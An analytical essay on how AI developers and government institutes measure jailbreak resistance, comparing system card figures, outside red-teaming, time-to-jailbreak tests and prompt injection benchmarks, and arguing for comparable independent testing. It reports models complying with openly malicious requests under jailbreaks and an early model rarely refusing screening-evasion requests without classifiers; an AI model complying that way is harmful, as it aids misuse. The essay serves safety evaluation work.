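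OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The set may favour the newer model, because OpenAI searches for jailbreaks automatically and uses what it finds to strengthen its safeguards. If the set includes attacks found on earlier models, some of the gain may not carry over to new attacks. The system card also has separate sections for static jailbreak tests and for tests that use multi-turn conversations.

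Other companies' figures are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety scores only as changes from an earlier Google model's scores, so readers can't work out the new scores without knowing the earlier ones. These scores don't come from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reuses a refusal test the company introduced with Grok 4.

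Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 card still has chapters on cyber risks, safeguards and agents, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a blogger who follows these documents closely. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists two sections on jailbreak robustness in OpenAI's newest card.

Anthropic does use an external benchmark, called Indirect Prompt Injection, to test for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, is its most robust model so far on this benchmark. Other companies could run it too, but it measures whether outsiders can hijack an agent, not whether users can misuse the agent.

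### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed every individual request. Seven didn't lead to a working attack. The other four did, but Anthropic says the critical steps didn't come from Fable 5.1. Anthropic counted none of the 11 as successes. That may well be fair, but a stricter evaluator could have counted the four that led to working attacks.

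A similar dispute had already become public in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

Another jailbreak technique led to US export controls. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic then brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is useful evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem, but because the figure covers only one known attack that Anthropic had already built a defence against, it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new one.

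Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks with partner organizations. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If other companies adopted the scale, readers could compare the weaknesses that testers find. But the scale wouldn't show how thoroughly each company had tested, and a company that tests lightly would find fewer serious jailbreaks.

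### Official tests

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measure robustness by how long experts take to find a jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that they found jailbreaks for every leading model they tested. Finding one took five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Scores on general capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards.

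Measuring how long experts take to break a system, rather than a success rate on fixed prompts, lets the experts adapt to each system and uses a unit that means the same thing at every company. But the result depends on the team's skill, so the measured time is only an upper bound on what the best attacker needs. Times from different teams also can't be compared directly. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. AISI broke another model in seven hours, but the testers and tasks were different, so Fable 5.1 isn't necessarily ten times as robust.

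In February 2026, the AI Security Institute also introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Like AutoAttack, it produces new attacks instead of reusing stored ones.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't always test a model's safeguards when it evaluates the model. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off to find out what they could do. The GPT-6 Astra card lists AISI evaluations of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, neither of which measures resistance to jailbreaks.

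The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has directly compared models from different companies. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while American reference models complied with 8%. A gap this large is informative even though the test used a known technique.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It doesn't name a benchmark or an attack, so it doesn't by itself make results from different evaluators comparable. The law does give companies a reason to hire outside evaluators, and Anthropic says it hires them under its framework for complying with the EU's code of practice and a Californian transparency law.

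### Tools and rules

The table covers the main tests of resistance to misuse described above, along with one by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

| Test | Public benchmark named | Attack | Who ran it | Comparable between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, rewind-attacker | No | Adapts during the test | Anthropic | No, only between Claude models |
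| Fable 5.1, outside red-teaming | No | Mostly adapted, by people or software | Three outside firms | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | No, OpenAI's own set | Apparently a fixed set | OpenAI | No, only with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological safeguards | No, SecureBio's own | Set of test requests | SecureBio | Only if SecureBio tests other companies' models the same way |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automated safety tests | No, internal | No red-teaming | Google DeepMind | No, only with an earlier Google model |
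| Grok 4 Fast, refusals | No, xAI's own | Standard set of requests | xAI | No, only with Grok 4 |
| AISI, time to jailbreak | No | Adapted by experts | AISI | Yes, if the same team does the work |

None of these figures comes from JailbreakBench, HarmBench or the MLCommons benchmark, and AutoAttack can't attack text. The AI Security Institute's open software is the closest thing to a shared tool. The institute says governments, companies and academics use its Inspect toolkit and related programs. These provide a common way to run tests but not a common attack, whereas RobustBench supplied both.

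The underlying rules have carried over better, though unevenly. Anthropic's cyber tests follow the rule of attacking the defended system, but it ran the harmful-request tests in the same system card without the extra safeguards it uses in production. OpenAI's 91.5% figure seems to measure the model's trained refusals, not the complete system with classifiers.

Testing the complete system shows what the public faces, but testing each layer is also needed to show what happens if another fails. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several versions of the model. One benchmark consists of requests for help in evading screening. The model refused every request with all safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the classifiers off, unlike earlier OpenAI models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused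 every request on the benchmark. The complete system would have scored perfectly both before and after the fix, which would have hidden the fact that the early version depended almost entirely on its classifiers.

Few of the published figures follow AutoAttack's rule of counting a test case as lost if any attack succeeds. Suppose a company tries ten jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful tasks, and the model refuses 915 of the 1,000 requests. The refusal rate is 91.5%, however the 85 failures are spread across the tasks. Under AutoAttack's rule, the model would score 91% if the failures all fell on nine tasks, and 15% if they fell on 85 different ones.

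Outsiders can rerun some tests, but rarely the ones that companies run themselves. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models rechecked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them agreed. The study used the same attacks and judges on all three models, which is close to RobustBench's approach. The recheck can remove false successes but can't recover real ones that the first check missed, so the success rates may be somewhat too low. The study also covers only one company's models.

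Even an exact rerun of a test may give a different result. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so a researcher who sends thousands of jailbreaks might face a stricter system than an ordinary user does. RobustBench avoids a similar problem by banning randomized classifiers.

There is little evidence that AutoAttack and RobustBench directly influenced the tests in the table. The clearest documented link is JailbreakBench, which none of those tests uses. Anthropic credits neither AutoAttack nor RobustBench in its account of how it tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. People could still have brought ideas from that research with them, as Carlini may have when he joined Anthropic in 2025. But the use of hired testers and adaptive attacks could just as well come from security firms, which were breaking into clients' systems on request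 long before researchers studied adversarial images.

### Private tests and comparable figures

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak is more severe if attackers can easily obtain it, so publishing one increases its severity. Private tests are also harder to train against, as MLCommons argues. Companies test partly to find and fix weaknesses before release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's report, and they don't need a public score for that.

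These reasons justify keeping the attacks secret, but not making the results impossible to compare. A customer or regulator can't tell from two private tests with different tasks whether Fable 5.1 resists misuse better than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz asks for less in a review of Google's reporting on Gemini 3, where he objects that the company didn't name its outside testers. Named testers could at least confirm the basic facts when a model comes out. Anthropic names its testers, and SecureBio published its own account of GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the release.

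An independent tester could meet both concerns by keeping one adaptive attack private, running it with the same effort against each company's complete system, and publishing each company's results. The AI Security Institute already has much of what it would need to do this: experts, an automated attack, and working relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI. But it describes those relationships as voluntary, so a company that expected to rank badly could decline to take part.
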